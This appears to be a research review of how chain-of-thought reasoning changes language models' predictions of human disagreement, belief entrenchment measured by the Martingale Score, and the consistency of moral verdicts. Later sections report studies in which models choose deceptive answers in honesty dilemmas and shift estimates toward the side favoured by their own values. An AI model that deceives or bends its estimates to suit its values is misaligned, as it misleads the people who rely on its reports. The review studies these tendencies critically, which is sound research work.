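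The model predicted what share of annotators would choose a label. If the true share for item d is p_d and the prediction is p̂_d, the error over n items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_d |p_d-\hat p_d|.$$

The researchers also measured whether the model predicted more disagreement on the items where people disagreed more. They took a random sample of 1,000 items from each dataset, as well as 200 divided items on which the minority view had between a third and half of the labels.

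They compared ordinary models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give responses people prefer, with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models that had learned from its traces. The ordinary models answered either directly or after a prompt to reason. These are the average errors on divided items, across five model sizes and all five datasets:

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five labelled examples |
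|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, prompted to reason | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1-type | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The R1-type models did better than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons on divided items, and results on the random samples were mixed. Prompting the RLHF models to reason improved their predictions on divided items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Without examples in the prompt, the R1-type models also beat direct answers on four of the five datasets, on average.

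All six averages in the table are poor. Because the minority share was always at least a third, a model that predicted an even split every time would have had an error of at most 0.167. The models must often have predicted too much agreement or put the majority on the wrong side. Small language models trained on thousands of human labels did better, and one had an average error of 0.156. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a related approach and trained text-grading models to match the spread of human ratings instead of the most common rating.

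Ni and colleagues call the R1-type models "RLVR" models, but four of the five were trained to imitate R1's traces and did not go through RLVR. The result is therefore about models trained on long reasoning in general. The researchers read 40 responses on which R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 differed most. R1 usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while V3 considered people's different backgrounds. R1 may make this assumption because it was trained on problems with one right answer, but 40 responses can't establish the cause.

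### Calibration is a different skill from predicting disagreement

These results are compatible with the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. Suppose 60% of people call a post hateful. A model asked for the majority label should answer "hateful" with nearly 100% confidence, since that answer is correct. But that figure would be about 40 points too high as an estimate of how many people agree. Ni and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated about its own correctness and still fail to report any disagreement.

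Sampling frequency can mislead in the same way. A model that always identifies the majority label correctly will give that label every time, whether the majority is 60% or 95%. The researchers also asked models for the most likely label ten times and used the frequency of each answer as the predicted share. On divided items, asking for a percentage directly was more accurate in 98% of comparisons.

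*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities seven reasoning models gave to possible answers, before and after reasoning, with the distribution of human answers. The questions came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. After reasoning, the models' probabilities were closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 comparisons, usually by a small amount.

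The researchers then gave each model the traces written by the others. In one set of items, the choice of trace accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of model accounted for 83% of the variation in that distance. The trace therefore almost completely determined which answer was most probable, while the model's existing tendencies mostly determined how probability was shared among the answers. The experiment measured probabilities after a single trace, so it doesn't show how answers would spread over repeated runs.

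Models reflect some of the disagreement among people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found average agreement of about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about legal questions on which human annotators agreed less. Both findings suggest that a model's uncertainty contains information that would be lost if it always gave a firm answer, though neither isolates the effect of reasoning.

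### The Martingale Score

Human labels show whether a model's final answer reflects disagreement, but not whether its reasoning was fair to both sides. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that needs neither labels nor an answer key. It is based on the idea that rational people can't predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who expects to be 80% confident after thinking further should already be 80% confident.

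Large changes are still allowed. A person who is 60% confident might be equally likely to end at 90% or 30%, because the average is still 60%. Let b be a belief at one step and Δb the change by the next. The rule, called the martingale property, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b]=0.$$

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

$$M=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b,b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)}.$$

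If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero and so is M. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if a model overreacted to each new argument.

The researchers tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, and opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. The models reasoned step by step under one of three conditions: with no special instruction, when told to question their prior opinion, or when told to argue only for it. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups.

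The average slope was 0.103 on ChangeMyView and 0.037 on forecasts. It was higher on ChangeMyView in all 18 comparisons that used the same model and instruction. For paper decisions, He and colleagues give an average of 0.086, but the 18 slopes they publish average 0.057. The higher figure matches the slopes only if the three negative ones are left out or counted as positive.

These slopes are for a single reasoning step, so a small bias can grow. Suppose beliefs move away from 0.5 at a constant rate. After n steps,

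$$b_n=0.5+(1+M)^n(b_0-0.5).$$

A model that starts at 0.60 would then move as follows:

| Steps | Slope of 0.103 | Slope of 0.037 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

A model that starts at 0.40 would fall to 0.06 after 15 steps with the larger slope. Mild leanings in opposite directions would both become near-certainties. Real beliefs can't follow this formula for long, because it soon gives probabilities above one. The slope is also an average over many questions, so it may not apply to each one.

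Having two copies of a model debate seemed to help with forecasts, where none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, but several slopes remained clearly positive on the other questions. He et al. also found that setups with scores further from zero made worse forecasts, as measured by the Brier score. This is a reason to take the score seriously, though a comparison across setups can't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

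### Does a positive score show that the model became entrenched?

The beliefs in this study are estimates by another model, GPT-4o, which read each reasoning trace and gave a probability after every step. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score measures how convincing the text was to a reader. That may differ from the reasoning model's confidence while writing it. Tu and colleagues found that a trace can sway a weak judge considerably.

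An opening that understates a settled view would also produce a positive slope. Suppose a model's views are fixed before it writes, at 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest. It begins each response with a balanced introduction, so the judge scores the openings at 0.7 and 0.3. The scores are 0.8 and 0.2 at the next step, and 0.9 and 0.1 at the one after. The slope is about 0.38, several times the ChangeMyView average, even though the model's views stayed the same throughout.

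The judge received the whole trace at once, although it was instructed to score each step using only the text up to that point. If the conclusion slightly biased the judge's first score, that would have the same effect as a cautious opening.

The mathematics of sampling also supports this explanation. Gonzàlez I Català et al. showed that a model's answer distribution partway through a trace equals the average of the distributions it could have after the next step. If researchers measured belief by letting the model finish the trace many times, the expected Martingale Score would therefore be zero for any model, however stubborn its arguments sounded. A positive score must come from a difference between how sure the text sounds and which answers the model was likely to reach. He et al. ran most models at a temperature of 0.1, so repeated runs would probably have reached similar conclusions,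 many of which may have been predictable before the first step.

The score can still identify a problem for readers. When a response moves from mild to strong support for a view, its argument seems to justify the extra confidence. If the direction of that shift was predictable from the opening, the argument is weaker evidence than it seems. But this predictability doesn't show that the model would have given a less extreme answer without reasoning.

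He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of three other models and two people. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78 with the other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with the two people, on no more than 20 problems each. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o. The other explanation remains possible, because every judge would read a cautious opening as cautious.

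Random errors by the judge push the score in the opposite direction. If the judge happens to score a belief too high, its next score will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that for a rational reasoner, independent errors with variance σ² give an expected slope of

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\sigma^2},$$

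where b is the true belief. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's errors have one of 0.05, the slope is −0.038. Errors of that size would hide a real slope about as large as the average on forecasts. Random noise therefore can't explain the positive slopes, and may have made them look smaller than they were.

All three negative slopes came from paper decisions where the model had been told to argue only for its existing belief, even though that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps the first step was already so one-sided that the judge's belief had little room to move further. If so, a very entrenched model could get a low score.

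### Do newer reasoning models show the same pattern?

He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, but they did include DeepSeek-R1, which was significantly less entrenched than the others. Its slopes on ChangeMyView were between 0.050 and 0.053, while those of the other five models averaged 0.112. This could mean that training for reasoning reduces entrenchment. But R1 writes a trace before its visible response, so if the judge scored only the response, much of the change could have happened before the first step it scored.

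Akke and colleagues applied the score to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments, received the results and then chose more. A judge read their reasoning and estimated which options they favoured. After correcting for random errors by the judge, the researchers found negative slopes for all the models, which means the models overreacted to results rather than keeping too close to their earlier views. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

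This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the models here received new data between steps, while on ChangeMyView models had only their own arguments to respond to. A model could overreact to an experimental result and still build a one-sided case when it receives no new information. The closest test of reasoning without new data is a preliminary one in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which had OLMo-3.1-32B write a series of reasoning steps and answers to mathematics and science questions. The model's output drifted at first, contrary to the martingale property, and later became more stable. Neither study repeats the test on opinions with a newer model.

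Other methods give mixed evidence about whether reasoning protects a model's first view. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) looked at questions that two Qwen models got wrong when they answered directly. After full reasoning, the models gave the same wrong answer to between 26% and 62% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset. The highest figures came from a dataset with few options per question, where two wrong answers will often match by chance. A model might also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the fact it needs, even if its first answer didn't influence the second.

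Shen and Yao also asked Qwen3-8B to choose between its final answer and one from partway through its reasoning, when the two differed. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. On one dataset, it never chose the earlier answer when only that answer was right. This is a bias towards the later answer, which a model can have without being biased towards its initial view.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a belief when they receive evidence against it. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 model-task combinations, but turning on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that thinking generally made models harder for other models to persuade, which is useful when the first answer is right. It also found that models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones.

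*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes reasoning as pushing each prediction ever more confidently towards the side it was already drifting to. This seems to give stronger support for entrenchment, but the researchers grouped the traces by whether the final predictions for two paired cases agreed. Curves grouped by their endpoints will tend to move towards those endpoints, even if each step was unpredictable when the model wrote it.

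Reasoning can also favour one side regardless of where it starts, and the Martingale Score could be misleading here. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied estimates that could fall on either side of a threshold, where one side suited the model's values. When Claude Opus 4.8's first estimate was on the favoured side, its final answer was on that side 92% of the time. When its first estimate was on the other side, its final answer moved to the favoured side 48% of the time. If the favoured side counts as 1 and the other as 0, the average change is −0.08 when starting from the favoured side and +0.48 when starting from the other, a slope of −0.56. Under the Martingale Score, this would count as overreaction, although the model was six times as likely to cross towards the favoured side as away from it.

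## What does reasoning do to moral verdicts?

Reasoning changes some of a model's moral verdicts, but no experiment has yet shown that it makes a model give one verdict consistently when its answers were previously split. Many models already give nearly the same verdict every time, so reasoning can't make them much more consistent. There is better evidence that reasoning shifts models from one verdict to another, although the shifts are mostly small and their direction depends on the dilemma.

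The footbridge dilemma asks whether to push a stranger into the path of a runaway trolley to save five people. Suppose that, without reasoning first, a model answers no in 60% of runs and yes in 40%. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning would make it give the same answer, whether yes or no, in almost every run and with high confidence.

Testing how reasoning changes moral verdicts requires running the same model many times on each dilemma, with reasoning on and off. Three runs are too few to judge a single dilemma. A model that splits 60/40 between two verdicts gives three matching verdicts 28% of the time, and a model that splits 93/7 does so 80% of the time, so three matching verdicts could easily come from either. With 50 runs each, the two would be easy to tell apart.

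### Are models divided to begin with?

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 15 verdicts per scenario and measured their spread with normalized entropy, which is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 and 0.157 for DeepSeek. A model was more likely to change its verdict on an altered scenario if its verdicts on the original varied from run to run.

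People are much more divided than language models over which patient should receive a kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times at a temperature of 1. Among human participants, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% in each of the eight models with published figures.

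The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it often, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced it with options such as "I need more information". Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the people had made a choice.

These results are a baseline for how settled models' moral choices are. They don't measure the effect of reasoning, because the study never compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

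A yes-or-no format can also hide indecision. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 31 versions of the trolley problem and let it answer freely. It recommended intervening in 19 responses, advised against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. Its stated confidence was lower in several versions that described who the people were.

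That study varied the people and the switching mechanism, not reasoning, and kept one response per prompt. It is still a useful warning about the other experiments, because a study that accepts only yes or no would miss a change from "it depends" to a firm yes after reasoning.

### Five models with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, testing five models on 100 scenarios with and without reasoning. The scenarios included trolley problems, questions about loyalty and authority, and current issues such as predictive policing. For each scenario, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a label for the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their outcomes) or deontological (judging them by duties and rights).

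The requested format put the verdict before the explanation, so the answers without reasoning were close to direct answers. Madur ran each scenario three times per mode and compared the majority verdicts:

| Model | Temperature | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 84 | 6% | 11% |
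| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label on a model's rationale more often than it changes the verdict. That may be right, but the models chose between six framework labels and only two verdicts, so the labels had more ways to change. Even within a single mode, the labels varied across the three runs on 4 to 22 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the verdicts varied on 0 to 7.

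Some of the changed verdicts could be noise for the same reason. If a model is split 60/40 on a scenario, the majority verdicts from two separate sets of three runs will differ 46% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Among ten such scenarios, about seven would have mixed verdicts, the most Madur saw in any setting, and four or five would appear to change. Comparing two sets of runs in the same mode would show how many changes to expect by chance, but Madur doesn't report such a comparison.

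The amount of reasoning also differed greatly between models. Claude's averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what long deliberation would do. Gemini's no-reasoning setting was its minimal reasoning level, because Google doesn't let users switch reasoning off for that model.

### Agreement between models

Reasoning barely changed how often the five models agreed with one another. Madur measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

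Madur then looked at the 21 scenarios on which the five models had not all agreed before reasoning. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The p-value was 0.026, but the analysis included about 20 comparisons, and Madur acknowledges that the result would not be significant after correcting for them. On four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, a single model changed its verdict after reasoning.

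Random changes could produce the same pattern, because Madur sorted the scenarios by how much the models had disagreed without reasoning. When five models disagree on a yes-or-no question, only four or six of the ten pairs can agree, so agreement has more room to rise than to fall. When the models are unanimous, all ten pairs already agree, so agreement cannot rise. Averaging over all 100 scenarios avoids this problem, and Madur's figures imply that this average rose only from about 9.0 agreeing pairs to 9.1 with reasoning.

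Even a large rise in agreement between models would not have tested the hypothesis, which is about the spread of one model's verdicts. In the footbridge responses that Madur prints, Gemini approved of pushing the stranger with a confidence of 5 out of 5, and the other four models rejected it with a confidence of 4. Each model might give the same verdict in every run, even though the models disagree with each other. Reasoning could also make each model more consistent in a different verdict, which would narrow every model's distribution while lowering the agreement between them.

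Madur's data could still provide a rough test of narrowing. If reasoning made verdicts more uniform, fewer scenarios would have mixed verdicts across their three runs when reasoning was on. The paper gives only a range of 0 to 7 for such scenarios, without separating the two modes. According to the paper, the raw responses are public, along with files of entropy and confidence figures. With three yes-or-no verdicts, entropy can only be 0 or 0.92 bits, so these files could reveal a general trend but not how divided a model was on any one dilemma. They would also be of little use for the three models run at temperature 0, where answers vary little.

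### Dilemmas about honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found a more consistent shift. They wrote dilemmas in which telling the truth means losing something, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work when you would lose a raise by doing so. They varied the size of the loss, and made similar changes to DailyDilemmas, an existing set of dilemmas.

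The models chose between an honest option and a deceptive one, labelled A and B in random order. In one condition, the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters straight after the dilemma. In the other, they told the model to deliberate, either for a set number of sentences or with no set length, and then asked for a decision. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

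Without reasoning, models favored the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made that option more likely in every model family, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect, although the reasoning budget made almost no difference for Gemini. The paper shows the size of the shift only in charts. The dilemmas on which reasoning changed the answer from deception to honesty were mostly different for each model. For an average pair of models, only 17% of the dilemmas on which either model's answer changed this way were ones on which both did.

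A shift toward honest answers can narrow the answer distribution on one dilemma and widen it on another. If the chance of an honest answer rises from 80% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits. If it rises from 10% to 50%, entropy increases from 0.47 to 1 bit. Belief entrenchment alone would not explain a change from a deceptive answer to an honest one, because it would strengthen the deceptive answer.

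Part of the effect came from the instruction to deliberate. When the researchers forced an answer before the model had written any reasoning, the instruction by itself was often enough to turn a deceptive answer into an honest one. They also forced answers after each sentence and found that the model settled on its answer long before it stopped writing, and did so earlier when the answer was honest than when it was deceptive. These measurements cover only dilemmas on which the direct and reasoned answers differed, so the results may not hold for more typical cases.

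### Confident after one trace, different after another

Yuan and colleagues also sampled five reasoning traces per dilemma at a temperature of 1. When the first trace ended in a deceptive recommendation, the others often ended in an honest one. Honest recommendations changed much less often.

They interpret this as a sign that deceptive answers are inherently fragile, but a general preference for honesty would have a similar effect. Suppose a model recommends honesty in 80% of runs on every dilemma. Then 80% of further runs would disagree with a deceptive first answer, but only 20% would disagree with an honest one, even if neither kind of answer was more fragile.

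A test on the models' activations avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of traces that had led to the same recommendation and blended their final activations in varying proportions. For Gemma-3-12B, the probability of that recommendation stayed above 0.5 on all 192 paths between honest traces, but on only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. For Qwen-3-4B, it stayed above 0.5 on every path of both kinds, so the extra fragility of deceptive traces doesn't appear in every model.

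A finished trace can make a moral verdict look more settled than it is. In a sample of traces, Gemma-3-27B gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9 whether the recommendation was honest or deceptive, but resampling often reversed the deceptive ones.

The traces often read like balanced lists of pros and cons. To test whether the text revealed the verdict early, the researchers cut each of Gemma's traces just before the decision and had Gemini guess the outcome. Gemini was right about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. The text did contain useful information, since Gemini guessed honesty for 97% of the honest traces but only 47% of the deceptive ones, although Yuan and colleagues describe its accuracy on the deceptive traces as no better than chance. Still, the text often gave little sign of a deceptive recommendation that the model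 then made with high confidence.

### What "decisive" means in the trolley study

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Pull or Not to Pull?* that reasoning makes models more decisive. They tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, each presented under ten framings, such as utilitarianism, fairness and family loyalty. The models had to answer yes to pull the lever or no to leave it alone.

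The study measured decisiveness as the share of yes answers, so a model that refused to pull the lever in every run would count as completely indecisive, even though it always gave the same answer. Reasoning raised the share of yes answers by 7 percentage points in both Qwen and Gemini. This is a shift towards intervening, but it doesn't show whether the answers became more consistent. The researchers collected only one response for each combination of model, problem and framing, so they couldn't measure how much answers varied across repeated runs.

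The framing mattered much more than reasoning did. On average, the models pulled the lever in 82% of cases when told to follow utilitarianism and 31% when told to follow family loyalty.

The paper also reports that reasoning increased disagreement with the public, which it calls divergence, based on millions of votes from a website that hosts the same problems. The evidence for this is thin. The paper describes a drop in Claude Sonnet's match with the public, but its figures show an increase from 56% to 59%. In Qwen, reasoning led to more interventions without bringing the model closer to public opinion.

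### Settling on a random choice

A model can become more consistent by always recommending that the choice be made at random. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested seven models with reasoning on and off, in ten separate sessions per condition. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney and have the same prospects, but patient B's smoking, drinking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. The models could recommend patient A, patient B or a random choice between them.

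The models decided randomly in 81.5% of responses without reasoning and 88.0% with it. Human participants in an earlier study chose patient A 67.6% of the time. Reasoning also made five of the seven models rate patient B as more responsible, which brought their ratings closer to people's, but it did not make the models more likely to act on those ratings.

This result is the opposite of what Dickerson and colleagues found, although the two teams share members. To check whether the wording explained the difference, Hosseini and colleagues called the third option "flip a coin", and the models still preferred it. They attribute the result to the scenario, in which the two patients were identical except for past behaviour, which the models rated as an unfair basis for the decision. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that the models did weigh, such as age.

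A model that prefers to leave the choice to chance can give the same verdict every time without favouring either patient. One model might pick patient A in half its runs and patient B in the other half, while another always recommends a coin toss. Both give each patient an equal chance, but the first model's verdicts have an entropy of 1 bit and the second's have an entropy of zero. If reasoning turned the first model into the second, entropy would fall without either patient becoming more likely to be chosen.

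The 88.0% figure pools all seven models, so the rise doesn't establish that any one of them became more consistent. The figure would also rise if a single model switched from always choosing patient A to always deciding randomly, which is no more consistent. Hosseini and colleagues treat the change as slight and conclude only that reasoning did not move the models towards the human pattern.

### Which changes does the evidence support?

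The evidence best supports the view that reasoning changes which answer models favour, but the direction of the change varies across moral questions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), models voted on a fixed law in a simulated community that shares a resource. Reasoning slightly lowered approval of the law when the resource was abundant and raised it under severe scarcity. Under severe scarcity, reasoning raised approval when an added note was about harm, but not when the note was about fair procedure.

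The models' stated concerns were more stable than their votes. In 238 of the 252 cases where reasoning changed a vote from no to yes, the model had reported ethical concerns both with and without reasoning. Someone who saw only the votes would think reasoning had removed the objection.

It is plausible but unproven that reasoning narrows the spread of a model's moral verdicts. The study with the most runs per dilemma, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), sampled 60 answers to each of about 300 dilemmas from 22 models. Its main experiment kept reasoning off. Turning reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, as a check, moved the average probability of choosing the action that broke a moral rule by at most 2.5 percentage points. Adding morally relevant details, such as making the people at risk the decision-maker's family, usually moved it by 5 to 15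 points.

But an average can hide narrowing. Suppose a model breaks the rule 60% of the time on one dilemma and 40% on another, and reasoning changes these to 95% and 5%. The average is 50% both times, although the model has gone from divided to nearly certain on both dilemmas. Comparing each dilemma separately would reveal this. Even then, the 60 answers cover three question formats and two orders of the options, so some of their spread comes from how the question was presented rather than from repeated sampling.

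Reasoning may also widen the spread of verdicts. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 went against its usual choice in 4.4% of responses (about 37 of 840), compared with 0.8% (about 7 of 840) for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, but the difference is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

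Longer reasoning can also worsen answers to open questions. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) is a preregistered study that tested seven models with five lengths of reasoning and five repetitions. Longer reasoning lowered scores by about 17 percentage points on questions with deep uncertainty, including open-ended dilemmas, but did not lower them on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two leading models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

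Bogdan suggests that extended reasoning about a dilemma drifts between ethical framings and ends in a less coherent position. If so, different runs might also reach different verdicts. But the main result measures answer quality, not the spread of verdicts, and combines dilemmas with forecasts and strategic problems. For an open dilemma, the score also depends on what the researchers count as a good answer.

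Reasoning may make verdicts depend less on irrelevant details. Yuan and colleagues found that models tended to favour whichever option came last, and that more reasoning generally weakened this bias. Madur's models had little room to improve on reworded scenarios, because even without reasoning each gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs. With reasoning, two models fell from ten matching pairs to nine.

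Madur also tested ten scenarios in three versions that described different kinds of people. With reasoning, the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Madur recommends reasoning for uses where fairness matters, but no model's count fell by more than two, and some of the inconsistencies may have been justified. In one scenario, DeepSeek without reasoning excused an unemployed parent who stole food for hungry children but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. Many people would draw the same distinction between them.

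## Can probabilities measured after reasoning be read as moral credences?

Probabilities measured after reasoning can't be read as moral credences without other evidence for that reading. The probability of an answer after one trace mostly reflects what that trace concluded. The share of runs that reach a given verdict depends on how the model turns any beliefs it has into answers. Probabilities stated by capable models have done better in tests, but those tests covered factual questions.

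A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that eating meat is wrong thinks it is probably wrong but could be persuaded otherwise. Their credence is separate from how seriously wrong they think eating meat would be, and from whether they eat it.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of credences. The mentalist view treats them as real mental states that help cause behaviour, while the behaviourist view treats them as a formal way of summarizing an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense, because they want to know how a model processes a question and whether it is honest about its internal state.

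They think it is plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A model that can find its way around a simulated room, for example, might have degrees of belief about where things are, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. Even if models have credences, the usual methods could fail to measure them accurately.

### Measuring moral beliefs through choices

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure moral beliefs in models. The researchers tested 28 models on 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die.

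Their main measure, action likelihood, is the total probability of all the responses that express a preference for an action. They estimated it by sampling at a temperature of 1. To reduce the effect of wording, they used three question templates with the actions in either order, and averaged over the six versions:

$$\bar p(a)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}p(a\mid z).$$

Like Cox and colleagues, they measured uncertainty within each version separately from disagreement between versions, which distinguishes a model that is only sensitive to wording from one that is split on every version.

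Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Seven, including GPT-4 and an early Claude model, had clearer preferences, with an average entropy of about 0.7 bits, roughly an 80/20 split. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have given some of these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. Some of the recorded uncertainty was an artefact. When a model gave no valid answer in any run of a question template, the researchers entered a likelihood of 0.5, so a refusal could look like an even split.

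Later studies used the same scenarios with different measurements. Sauter and Schirmer reused 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and found that the models they tested, which were mostly newer, were much more decisive. In 19 of the 22 models, the median likelihood of choosing the action that broke a moral rule was below 0.5, and in newer releases it was often below 0.25. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) calculated action probabilities directly from the model's token scores. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) had models rate how firm their choices were.

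All of these studies measure choices or the strength of preferences. *BASIL* (2025), which examines whether models change their views too readily to please users, comes closer to measuring a credence because it has models estimate the probability that a given action is moral.

### Token probabilities and the problem of "it depends"

After a model reasons, its trace usually already contains the verdict, so the probability of the answer tokens mostly reflects the trace's content. Having the model answer directly avoids this problem, but we still need a rule for converting a probability over words into a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and argue that the obvious candidates fail.

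One way to calculate a credence is to divide the total probability of all the affirmative words by the combined total for yes and no, as Welch and colleagues did. Counting only "Yes" would miss answers such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". The division is needed because some probability goes to irrelevant words, so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1.

This last rule discards words such as "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express a view about the proposition, and this is especially damaging for moral questions. If a model asked whether a lie was wrong gives 0.20 to "Yes", 0.10 to "No" and 0.70 to "It depends", the rule returns a credence of 0.67 that the lie was wrong, based on only 30% of the probability. Hedging words are hard to include because a 12% chance of writing "probably" is the probability of the word, not a 12% credence in the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious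 way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses.

### Sampling frequency and the answering policy

Sampling frequency avoids some of these problems, since researchers can sort whole responses by meaning. But it also depends on the model's answering policy, which is how it turns a credence into an answer. A model with a credence of 0.7 in a verdict will give that verdict every time if it always chooses the best-supported one, but in only 70% of runs if it matches its answers to its credence. Unless researchers know the policy, they can't infer a credence from 100% agreement.

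Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence about this policy. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three factual areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then tested whether a single hidden number z, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is equivalent to

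$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=e^{\alpha}\left(\frac{z}{1-z}\right)^{\beta},$$

where α shifts the point at which the model starts to favour yes, and β sets how sharply it switches. With α at 0 and β at 1, a belief of 0.7 produces yes in 70% of runs. With β at 5, the same belief produces yes in 98.6%.

Stronger models came closer to a sharp switch. If moral questions work the same way, a more capable model will give more uniform verdicts even if its credences are no more extreme. Reasoning could narrow the answer distribution in a similar way, by making the model apply its policy more consistently without changing its degree of belief.

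The credence at which a model switches answers also doesn't have to be 0.5. Suppose a model treats wrongly pushing someone off a footbridge as four times as bad as wrongly holding back. It should then push only if its credence that pushing is right exceeds 0.8. With a credence of 0.7, it would refuse every time, and someone who took sampling frequency as credence would record that credence as zero.

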